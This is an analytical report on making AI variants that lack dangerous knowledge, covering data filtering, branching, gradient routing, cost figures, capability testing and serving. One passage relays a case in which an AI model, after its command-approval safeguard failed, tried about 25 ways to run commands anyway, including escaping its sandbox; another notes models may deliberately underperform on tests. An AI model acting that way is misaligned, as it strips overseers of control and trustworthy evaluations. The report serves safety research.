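In *branching*, the developer pretrains a base model on filtered data and copies it. One copy becomes the restricted variant, and the developer trains the other on the text the filter excluded to produce the unrestricted model. Unlike unlearning and distillation, branching doesn't require the developer to remove anything from the restricted copy, because that copy never trains on the sensitive text.

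Kyle O'Brien, the Deep Ignorance paper's first author, has suggested splitting the model into two copies after midtraining. One copy would go straight to post-training and serve more than 99% of users. It would know perhaps as much biology as a first-year doctoral student needs. Before post-training, the other copy would train on the filtered-out documents and any other sensitive material the developer has, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it. This would suit the alignment assistant, which could share a base model with the company's ordinary product and would not need its own pretraining.

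Roland and colleagues tested two versions of branching. In the first, they updated all the weights of each copy, mixing four parts general text with one part sensitive text so that the model would keep what it already knew. Each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, so training a branch took about 200 million, or 1.2% of the number used in pretraining. If pretraining cost $245 million, a branch would cost $3 million. The cost grows with the amount of text held back, so if a crude filter held back 8% of the corpus, the same recipe would take 40% as much compute as pretraining and cost $98 million.

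The second version trains a LoRA adapter for each subject. The base stays frozen, and training adjusts only pairs of thin matrices, each of which adds its output to that of one of the large weight matrices. Some of the large matrices have no such pair. Removing the adapter restores the filtered base exactly. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the adapters had about 49 million parameters each and matched separate filtered runs fairly closely. Roland and colleagues caution that their setting favours adapters, because there was little sensitive text and the models trained on the data only once. Adapters may lack the capacity for a longer second phase.

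With either version, the main model learns virology last. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites evidence that a model may learn less from text added after pretraining than from the same text mixed in throughout. The small experiments don't show this loss. On children's stories, the fully fine-tuned branches had a compute ratio of 1.03 on the topics added late, slightly better than a baseline trained on everything together. But stories are an easy test, and a company would want much stronger evidence before waiting until the end to teach its main model all of its security knowledge.

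### Gradient routing and SGTM

*Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and other researchers introduced in 2024, keeps the sensitive text in the training data throughout pretraining. In ordinary training, each document produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads across the network. Gradient routing uses document labels to limit which weights each document can adjust. If virology papers adjust only a reserved group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

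The 2024 version blocked gradients partway through the backward pass. This distorted the updates to weights that were supposed to train normally, and some general weights still learned from the sensitive text. Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to fix both problems. When a document is labeled sensitive, SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those for the general weights to zero. For some harmless documents, it switches off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining documents, including any whose label is uncertain, train the whole network.

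Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each model's *compute penalty*, which is one minus the compute ratio. For this ratio, the researchers fitted their curve to baseline models of four sizes instead of stages of one run.

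| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and it kept more knowledge of related subjects than one of the two filters but less than the other. Articles about medicine also contain biology, and SGTM seems to have kept much of the medicine while learning less of the biology. An alignment assistant could easily do without either subject, so this advantage matters more for a restricted model that the public will use.

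The 5% penalty on general knowledge (the paper's introduction gives 6%) would cost about $12 million on a $245 million run. The filters have negative penalties because the researchers kept the compute fixed and replaced the removed text with more general text. SGTM's shortfall is about 14% when measured against the weak filter instead of the unfiltered baseline. But dropping 3.7% of the text would not normally make a model 10% more efficient at everything else, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

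The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject to the baseline's level. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Half of the fine-tuning text was biology, so reversing SGTM took about 184 million tokens in total, or about 5% as many as pretraining. Shilov and colleagues also compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered model of the same general ability. The SGTM model relearned faster at first and then slowed to the same rate, so part of the removal was shallower than with filtering.

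These results are for the model after deletion. A developer that wants two models from one run also needs the full model, with its reserved weights intact, to be good at biology. With these settings, its biology penalty was 85%, so it had learned about as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues got a better compromise by reserving more units and letting biology text adjust some of the shared weights. The full model's biology penalty fell to 30%, with no loss in general knowledge, and the restricted model's was still 88%. But few companies would accept a 30% biology penalty in their main model, and GRAM is partly an attempt to do better.

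### How GRAM works

Each layer of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the factual knowledge. GRAM leaves the normal MLP in place as the *core* and adds a small *auxiliary module* beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is a sum:

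output = core(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + … + m_N × module_N(x)

Here x is the input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. For training purposes, it includes everything outside the modules, such as attention and embeddings.

A core batch contains general text and an auxiliary batch contains text on one sensitive subject. Two probabilities determine what each batch trains.

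| Batch | How often | Parts switched on | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 − p_cr | Core | Core |
| Core | p_cr | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology | p_as | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology | 1 − p_as | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

The first probability, *core robustness* (p_cr), trains the core to work with or without a module. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, setting it to 0 gave a compute ratio on core text of 0.98 with all modules deleted but only 0.87 with one switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. Setting it to 1 made the core depend on having a module, so deleting them all lowered the ratio to 0.79. Settings between 0.4 and 0.8 gave a ratio of about 0.93 with or without a module.

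*Auxiliary spread* (p_as) controls how much the core learns from sensitive text. It sets the central trade-off in GRAM, because raising it improves the main model but weakens the restriction. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the core from 0.90 to 0.97 and the retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the forgotten topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning then brought them to 0.97, so the restriction was about as weak as unlearning.

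The third setting, the *auxiliary factor* (p_af), controls how often each sensitive dataset appears in training. When sensitive data appears more often, the model trains on less core text, so total compute stays the same. Each module has its own optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, because a shared one would carry momentum from earlier batches into weights that the current batch should not change.

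After training, the developer deletes the modules for the subjects a variant should lack. It can also turn a module partly on by scaling its output between 0 and 1. Roland and colleagues found that raising the scale from 0 to 1 gradually restored the model's knowledge of that module's subject and left performance on core text unchanged. A partial setting could be useful for a customer who needs only some virology.

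### The 800-million-parameter test

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM against the alternatives on children's stories, using a 26-million-parameter model. Four of the 48 story topics stood in for sensitive subjects.

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
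| Branching, all weights | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Branching seems to forget best, but mainly because its base model was weaker. Each method had the same total compute, and the branches probably used about a quarter of it, which left less for the base model. The four topics made up about a twelfth of the stories, and each branch mixed two parts core text with one part topic text. This handicap nearly disappears when sensitive text is rarer.

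Sensitive data was rarer in the second test, which used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and code. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general scientific papers went through the same processing as the sensitive ones, so the models couldn't score well on virology just by learning how papers look.

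Each method had to produce five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four with the core plus one subject. GRAM and LoRA came close to the filtered models on all the measures, including after fine-tuning on half a million tokens from a forgotten subject. GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98 with its module fully on, compared with 0.95 for LoRA.

GRAM achieved this even though its core trained on a fair amount of virology. In this experiment, the researchers froze the general weights for only half of the batches on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's description is of the strictest setting, in which those weights are frozen for every such batch. The researchers also showed the model virology three times as often as its share of the data. Taken at face value, these figures mean the core could learn from the equivalent of one and a half passes through the virology papers. The module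 was on during all of those updates and presumably absorbed most of the material.

The cybersecurity result is weak evidence about hacking ability. The sensitive text consisted of research papers on security, networking and operating systems, while 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code stayed in the core. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it would only modestly reduce a strong coding model's ability to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel.

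Four modules allow sixteen combinations, and Roland and colleagues note that filtering would need sixteen training runs to produce them all. They report results for six: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. With all four on, the virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although GRAM had never trained with more than one module active. LoRA got worse in every category when the researchers summed all four adapters. The ten combinations of two or three modules probably work too, but a developer should test any that it plans to use.

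This advantage hardly matters for the alignment assistant, because the developer needs only two profiles, one with all the restricted subjects and one with none. It could train one adapter, or one full branch, on all those subjects together, with nothing to combine.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the text in proportion and keeping sensitive material at 1% of it. For the profile that keeps virology and forgets the other three subjects, GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at every size. Core and virology performance stayed near the baseline, and the compute ratio on forgotten subjects fell as the models grew. A small model predicts a physics paper mostly through general skill with language, but a larger model already has that skill, so more of its further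 improvement comes from learning physics.

Resistance to fine-tuning also grew with model size, but partly because the attack used the same half a million tokens on every model. That is equal to about 22% of the text on a subject that the smallest baseline trained on, but only 0.2% of what the largest trained on. An attacker who scaled up the fine-tuning data along with the model might not find larger models any more resistant. A lower ratio also doesn't mean less knowledge in absolute terms, since the larger restricted models still predicted the forgotten subjects better than the smaller ones.

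At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score jumped well above the trend because the researchers had changed how they added up gradients. When a batch is too large to process at once, the trainer splits it into micro-batches and sums their gradients before updating the weights. At smaller model sizes, gradients from general text could get mixed into the updates for the auxiliary modules, which weakened what the modules learned. The researchers compensated by showing the sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the mixing but did not lower this multiplier, called the auxiliary factor, to match.

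The researchers checked this explanation on a 200-million-parameter model with the auxiliary factor at 1. Fixing the mixing raised GRAM's ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 on core text and from 0.75 to 1.11 on retained subjects, while the forgotten subjects stayed at about 0.7. This accounts for the jump and suggests that the earlier GRAM scores were, if anything, slightly too low. But the researchers made only one run at each of the two largest sizes, so the most important point on the curve comes from a single run with the wrong setting. That run also used only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If half of Grok 4's compute went to pretraining, its pretraining used about 80,000 times as much.

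### When labels are missing

Filtering and branching both treat an unlabelled document as harmless, so a virology paper that the classifier misses goes into the base model. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by removing them from a random half of the data for a set of 400-million-parameter models. On unlabelled batches, GRAM switched on all its modules and updated the whole network. After the modules were deleted, GRAM's ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM scored 0.96 on core text, slightly below the 0.99 of the other two methods.

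The probable cause is *absorption*. Once the virology module has learned to predict virology from labelled papers, it also responds to unlabelled ones, and most of the adjustment happens in the module. With a filter, by contrast, the model learns in full from every document the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the network only as much as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model, a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

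This is the best argument for routing over filtering, but it depends on which labels are missing. If a random half of the virology papers are unlabelled, they look much like the labelled half. But real classifiers miss particular kinds of text, such as lecture transcripts or papers in Chinese, so the module may have no labelled examples similar enough to start the absorption. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem.

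A careful developer should also expect to miss far fewer than half of the labels, since O'Brien's blocklist missed only 2% of the sensitive documents in its tests. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM still removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but the model's English was only as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. On a $245 million run, that would be a loss of $49 million, enough to buy a much better classifier.

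### DEMix and NULLs

GRAM's large shared core is essential. DEMix, an earlier design by Suchin Gururangan and other researchers, gives each subject its own MLP of equal size, with no shared MLP. When Roland and colleagues tried it on the children's stories, DEMix scored 0.25 on core text and 0.18 on retained topics. Each module had to learn basic English for itself, and the modules for rare topics had very few stories to learn it from. Sensitive subjects are a small part of any training corpus, so a restricted lineage would have the same problem.

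Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) describe a method called NULLs in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. It keeps a shared core but divides the rest of the network far more finely, giving each source of text its own random selection of neurons from a common pool. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article used 100. To forget an article, the developer stops using its selection or sets those neurons to zero.

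Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with retraining the model without the article. Both methods removed the facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also mentioned. Ordinary unlearning damaged both kinds at about the same rate. In a second test, on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in under ten steps.

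NULLs is better suited to removing one article at a publisher's request than to removing virology. Every document still updates the shared neurons, and the method relies on interference from all the other text to erase what they learn from only one source. Facts about viruses appear in thousands of papers, so if each paper were its own source, the shared neurons would learn those facts. A developer could treat all of virology as a single source, which would make NULLs more like GRAM, but without GRAM's control over how often virology text updates the core. The published design also computes every neuron in the pool and then multiplies most of the results by zero, which would waste a lot of compute in a large run.

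### What one run saves

Roland and colleagues say that GRAM needs only a fifth of the training compute of filtering, which is correct for the five profiles in their experiment. Filtering takes one training run per profile and GRAM takes one in total, so the compute is divided by the number of profiles. With two profiles, an unrestricted main model and one restricted assistant, GRAM needs half the compute of filtering.

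It is slightly less than that if GRAM makes the core worse. Let N be the number of profiles and r the compute ratio on core text. Training a GRAM model for about 1/r times as long should make up the loss, so

saving ≈ N × r

| Profiles | Core ratio | Separate filtered runs | One GRAM run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | $1,225 million | $247 million | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 0.99 | $490 million | $247 million | 2.0 times |
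| 2 | 0.94 | $490 million | $261 million | 1.9 times |

These figures cover only pretraining, which costs $245 million a run. If each variant also needed its own $245 million of reinforcement learning, producing two profiles from one pretraining run would cut the total by only a quarter, from $980 million to about $740 million.

Because the developer would pay for the main model anyway, the extra cost of the restricted variant's weights falls from $245 million to between $2 million and $16 million. Branching offers a similar saving, at an extra cost of $3 million or more for each restricted subject. Unlearning is far cheaper than any of these, at perhaps $200,000, so a developer that can accept knowledge being suppressed rather than removed has little reason to change how it pretrains.

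The GRAM figures assume that a developer can fix a weaker core by training longer. This assumption is a problem because the main model, which earns the revenue and competes with other companies' best, uses the same core. If a company trains a separate restricted model and it turns out 6% worse, only that model is affected. At the recent growth rate in training compute, about fivefold a year, a 6% loss equals two weeks of progress and a 1% loss equals two days. Two weeks may be tolerable if the developer knows the loss in advance, but the developer can't know it until the run is over, and a routing mistake could increase it. The smaller GRAM runs show how easily that could happen, since a bookkeeping detail in the gradient mixing moved the ratio on retained subjects from 1.11 to 0.75.

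The main model may also be more expensive to run. With all four modules on, the 800-million-parameter GRAM model has about a quarter more parameters than its baseline, though modules an eighth of that size worked well in the half-labelled test. The developer also has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining. If it later decides to restrict a branch of chemistry too, it will have no chemistry module to delete and will need to use unlearning or do a new training run.

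### Obstacles to using it in a frontier model

Nobody has published a test of gradient routing on a mixture-of-experts model, which already sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. A developer would have to fit labelled modules into that routing scheme. Roland and colleagues expect a production version to take significant effort and add complexity that developers may not want.

They also don't know how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Post-training could move virology knowledge from its module into the core, or change the core so much that the module no longer fits. GRAM's advantage over LoRA is also tentative. On the Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues describe the results on combined modules and missing labels as two isolated experiments that may not hold in general. LoRA is simpler and looks like the better first choice for a developer with only two profiles.

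Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

Open-weight models may offer a stronger reason to try. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. A few days later, in *Our position on open-weights models* (July 27, 2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on such models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could use GRAM or LoRA to make such a model by removing the sensitive modules before release and keeping the full model for itself. The removed weights would be missing from every released copy, but people who download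 the model could fine-tune it for as long as they like to try to restore the lost capabilities.

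## Post-training, testing and serving each variant

A restricted base model can do little more than continue text. The developer still has to turn it into a research assistant, confirm that it lacks virology knowledge and can still do research, and run it on dedicated machines. Testing one variant costs roughly half a million dollars, and serving it to a small group of researchers costs about a million dollars a year. Post-training could cost almost nothing or as much as pretraining, depending on how much the developer can reuse from the parent model.

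### What the variant can reuse

A developer that has finished training the parent model already has a large stock of training tasks, grading programs, example answers and settings that work. It can reuse all of these for the variant after removing the material on virology and cyberattack. It can't directly reuse the results of the parent's reinforcement learning, because those are changes to the parent's weights. Whether it has to pay for reinforcement learning again depends on how it made the variant.

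| How the developer made the variant | What it can reuse | What it runs again | Cost at Grok 4's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning on the finished parent | All of post-training | Perhaps a short repair | Close to zero |
| Filtered or branched base, with its own reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders and examples | Reinforcement learning | About $245 million |
| Filtered or branched base that imitates the parent | The parent's records of completed tasks | Imitation training | $0.1 million to $11 million |
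| Deletable module or adapter | Perhaps everything, if the separation survives post-training | Unknown | Unknown |

Imitation takes so much less compute than reinforcement learning that most developers would probably try it first, then add a short round of reinforcement learning to fix what it missed. But with imitation, an unrestricted model generates much of the variant's training data.

### How post-training can restore the capability

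Training on text from other models is already normal. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training sources for Claude Opus 4.7. If a parent model trained on virology generates examples of careful scientific reasoning, some will probably be about viruses, and the variant will learn from them.

A small amount of text may be enough to restore a missing capability. Copying the parent's skills was assumed earlier to take a million records of 50,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens. If one token in 100,000 dealt with virology, the variant would train on half a million tokens about it, as many as Roland and colleagues use when they try to restore a missing capability. The variant may learn less from text scattered among other material than from the same text presented together, but a developer shouldn't count on that.

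Screening all the records takes little compute. Even a model as large as the parent, with 100 billion active parameters, would need only about 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $19,000 at 30% utilisation. Deciding what to drop is harder, especially for cyberattacks.

A developer can start by dropping security tasks from reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But an ordinary task can also turn into hacking practice. The blogger TheZvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, relays a case involving Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A user asked the model to move some code. When the safety program that approved its commands stopped working, the model spent about 70 exchanges trying some 25 ways to run commands anyway, including ways to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

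Nobody would have labelled that task as security training. If a similar attempt succeeded and earned a reward during reinforcement learning, or ended up among the records that a student model imitates, the model being trained would learn some of the skills the developer wanted to leave out. The developer therefore has to screen the model's actions as well as the task description.

The variant may also pick up knowledge from what it reads during training. If its tasks include searching the scientific literature, it will come across virology papers, and training can then strengthen whatever it writes about them. Developers can easily block those sources in the training environment, but it is harder to keep out hacking skill that comes with better programming. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that any skill at them probably reflects general gains.

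### The experiment with Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement does not describe the method, give its cost or compare the model with a version trained without these efforts. The test results that TheZvi reports from the model's system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) are hard to interpret without that comparison.

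| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | |

Opus 4.7 was notably better than its predecessor at software engineering, so its flat CyberGym score could mean that the effort worked. But its rate of partial success against Firefox doubled. The large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the effort worked either, because Mythos Preview is a bigger and generally stronger model. Moonshot's published comparison of Kimi with and without the cuts is much more informative.

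Anthropic did not rely on the training. It released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that sort security requests into three groups. By default, they block prohibited uses and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, and allow less risky ones. Security professionals can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for wider access. Opus 4.7 scores 96% on Cybench, so it still has extensive knowledge of how to attack computers, whatever the experiment removed.

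### Testing for a missing capability

A developer can show that a variant is good at research by having it do research. Failing a virology test is weaker evidence that the variant lacks virology knowledge, because a model with the knowledge still in its weights can fail by refusing, misunderstanding the question or deliberately underperforming.

Evaluators test for misuse mainly by running automated tests, asking experts to attack the model, and holding human uplift trials, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Uplift trials are modelled on clinical trials and measure how much the model helps people with a task. LAB-Bench, an automated test of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reading the literature and manipulating DNA sequences.

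These methods normally test the model without modifying it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that prompting cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, so the result depends on the tester's skill. Fine-tuning on chosen data can bring out hidden abilities, as in the English-Korean experiment of Lee and colleagues, and gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

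Fine-tuning tests are also more expensive. The earlier estimate for training a model the size of Kimi K3 was $1,100 an hour. At that rate, twenty tests with different data and settings would cost $110,000 if each took five hours, including loading and scoring the model. A frontier developer also has no obvious baseline for the results. Roland and colleagues could compare each model with one that had never seen the subject, but at this scale that model would cost $245 million. The developer would have to extrapolate from pairs of smaller models.

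Anthropic sometimes avoids this work by comparing a new model with a stronger one that it has already tested. Anthropic (2026) judged the catastrophic risks of deploying Claude Opus 4.8 to be low partly because the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. A developer could likewise rely on the parent model's safety case for a restricted variant if the variant also kept the parent's protections. But restricted variants are made so that they can run with fewer protections, and the developer needs evidence about the variant itself to justify removing them.

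### What the tests cost

Testing whether the variant can still do research requires long tasks. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A run of MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, costs about $5,500. One pass through RE-Bench's seven research engineering problems costs only $140 to $840 in chip time.

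Developers need to test an agent more than once because its results vary between runs. On τ-bench, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt can fall to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating PaperBench eight times costs $76,000. Developers can shrink static question sets a hundredfold and still rank models correctly, but Hugging Face finds that they can shrink agent tests by a factor of 3.5 at most.

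Tests of a missing capability may cost more per task than tests of a retained one. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models tried to translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Failed runs cost an average of $57, compared with $28 for successful ones. Harder tasks probably explain much of that gap, but an agent that lacks a skill may also keep trying until it runs out of budget, and a good restricted variant should fail nearly every task in its forget domains.

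The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested a skill close to what the alignment assistant needs. It asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a program that people had already heavily optimised. The Decoder reports a limit of $10,000 per run. Each agent had continuous access to four H100 machines, and its experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent progress of two older models was noise.

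METR's test measures the size of the improvement, not just success or failure, so it needs fewer runs to detect a difference between two models. This makes it useful to a developer looking for a small loss of research skill. However, it covers only one problem, and METR warns that a model may do unusually well if its developer trained it on that problem.

A basic set of tests for one variant might look like this:

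| Test | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating papers | Eight PaperBench runs | $76,000 |
| Speeding up training | Five $10,000 runs each for the variant and the parent | $100,000 |
| Fine-tuning attacks | Twenty tests of five hours | $110,000 |
| Expert attacks | 1,000 hours at $150 | $150,000 |
| Total | | $436,000 |

The hourly rate is METR's estimate for skilled machine-learning work, and the number of hours is a guess. An uplift trial with 50 participants working 40 hours each would add $300,000 at the same rate. PaperBench's price is based on o1, an older OpenAI model, and a current agent could cost more or less. Even if the true total were five times as high, it would be under 1% of the cost of a $245 million pretraining run.

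The tests also take time. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and may find only obvious problems. A developer that keeps its variant in-house already has full access to the weights and could skip outside evaluation, but it would then be checking its own work. Four weeks of testing would take up a sizeable part of the assistant's useful life if the developer replaces it every few months.

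### Paying for idle machines

A separate set of weights takes up memory whether or not anyone is using it. A variant with 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, needs 2.8 terabytes for its weights. Four machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have 4.5 terabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) cites an October 2026 rental price of $4.59 per H200-hour, or $2.29 for spot capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. At the higher price, renting all 32 chips for a year costs $1.29 million.

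At 10% utilisation, these chips could generate about 16,000 tokens a second. If 20 alignment researchers each ran two copies of the assistant for 40 hours a week, with each copy generating 50 tokens a second, they would use 3% of that capacity, averaged over the whole week.

| Use | Tokens per year | Share of capacity | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 copies in working hours | 15 billion | 3% | $86 |
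| 40 copies day and night | 63 billion | 13% | $20 |
| 300 copies day and night | 473 billion | 95% | $2.70 |

In June 2026, Anthropic charged the public $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. In the first case, the researchers' private model would cost more than this per million output tokens, even without a spare set of machines for breakdowns. In the last case, there is almost no waste. An alignment assistant that needs little supervision may well run in hundreds of copies, so low use is a bigger problem for variants that only a few people need, such as the vaccine laboratory's model.

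Rarely used models can waste a lot of capacity. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li et al., 2025) reports Alibaba data from a marketplace that served 779 models on about 30,000 chips. The least popular 94.1% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of the chips. By those figures, a request to an unpopular model tied up, on average, about 16 times as much hardware as a request to a popular one.

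Several models can share a chip, but most systems switch between them only when a request finishes. If M models each receive requests at random at an average rate λ, and a request takes T seconds, then on average

busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

At the marketplace's typical rate, a model received one request every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 such models, about 47 would be busy at any moment, so the operator would need about 47 chips. Aegaeon needs fewer chips because it can pause a model in the middle of an answer while another generates a few tokens. It can serve up to seven models per chip, and in a trial deployment it reduced the number of chips from 1,192 to 213.

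The models in that deployment had at most 72 billion parameters. Every switch to a 2.8-trillion-parameter variant would require swapping about 88 gigabytes on each of 32 chips. The chips can load in parallel, so this might take only seconds, but Xiang and colleagues did not test any model close to that size.

A small research group can take the simpler option of shutting the variant down at night and on weekends. If other teams can use the chips in those hours, its share of the bill falls from $1.29 million to about $306,000. For cloud companies with less predictable users, *SageServe* (2025) proposes forecasting demand and moving machines between models accordingly. It uses data from over 10 million requests to four models.

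### Sharing machines through modules and adapters

A deletable module or an adapter avoids most of this waste because every profile shares the same core. In Roland and colleagues' five-profile experiment, separate models needed five times as many parameters in total as one ordinary model. GRAM modules and LoRA adapters added at most 10% to the active parameters of the MLP layers. Requests from the alignment assistant and the vaccine laboratory could run on the same machines, with different modules switched on. But Roland and colleagues only counted parameters and did not time a working service.

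Ten percent more computation costs little for a research group but could cost a lot for the main product. If a developer spends $1 billion a year serving its main model and every request uses the modules, the extra computation could cost up to $100 million a year, while a separate deployment for 20 researchers costs $1.3 million. Separate weights could therefore easily be cheaper for a developer that needs only one small internal variant.

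The comparison changes if the public gets the restricted profile too. Then the modules run only for the few users permitted to use them, and ordinary requests cost no more than before. Smaller modules would also reduce the added cost. A developer choosing between the two designs therefore needs to know how many variants it wants and what share of its traffic will use the modules on sensitive subjects.

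### Staff and paperwork

No developer seems to have published what it spends on staff for each variant, but developers' accounts of ordinary releases show what the work involves. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it advised customers to retune their prompts and the software around the model, because the new version followed instructions more literally than the old one. A restricted variant with different weights could differ from its parent in similar ways, so its developer can't assume the parent's settings will work.

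An engineer who installs the parent model's safeguards on a variant would also have to test the combination. According to TheZvi, Opus 4.7 resisted malicious instructions well when it operated a computer, but adding safeguards made the results worse, and Anthropic had no explanation.

Each variant also needs documentation. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and plans a broader risk report every three to six months. The card for Opus 4.7 was 232 pages long. An internal variant doesn't need a public document of that length, but someone still has to record what it lacks, who may use it and who may change its weights. Outside testers add work too. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up secure access, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

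Five full-time people at $150 an hour would cost $1.5 million a year, and experienced engineers at a frontier company probably cost much more. The team size is a guess, but on this estimate staff could cost as much as the machines.

### One model behind classifiers: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic avoids most of these costs by selling one model under two names. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model and have the same price. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for users of Mythos 5. It also planned a programme for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber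 ones, which is close to the profile the vaccine laboratory needs.

Changing a profile this way changes which classifiers apply to an account, so the developer needs no new weights, post-training or machines. The developer still has to pay for running the classifiers. If a classifier has a billion parameters and reads everything that a model with 100 billion active parameters processes, it adds about 1% to the computation. Sending the 20 researchers' 15 billion tokens a year to the parent model's busy machines would cost about $40,000, compared with $1.29 million for a deployment of their own.

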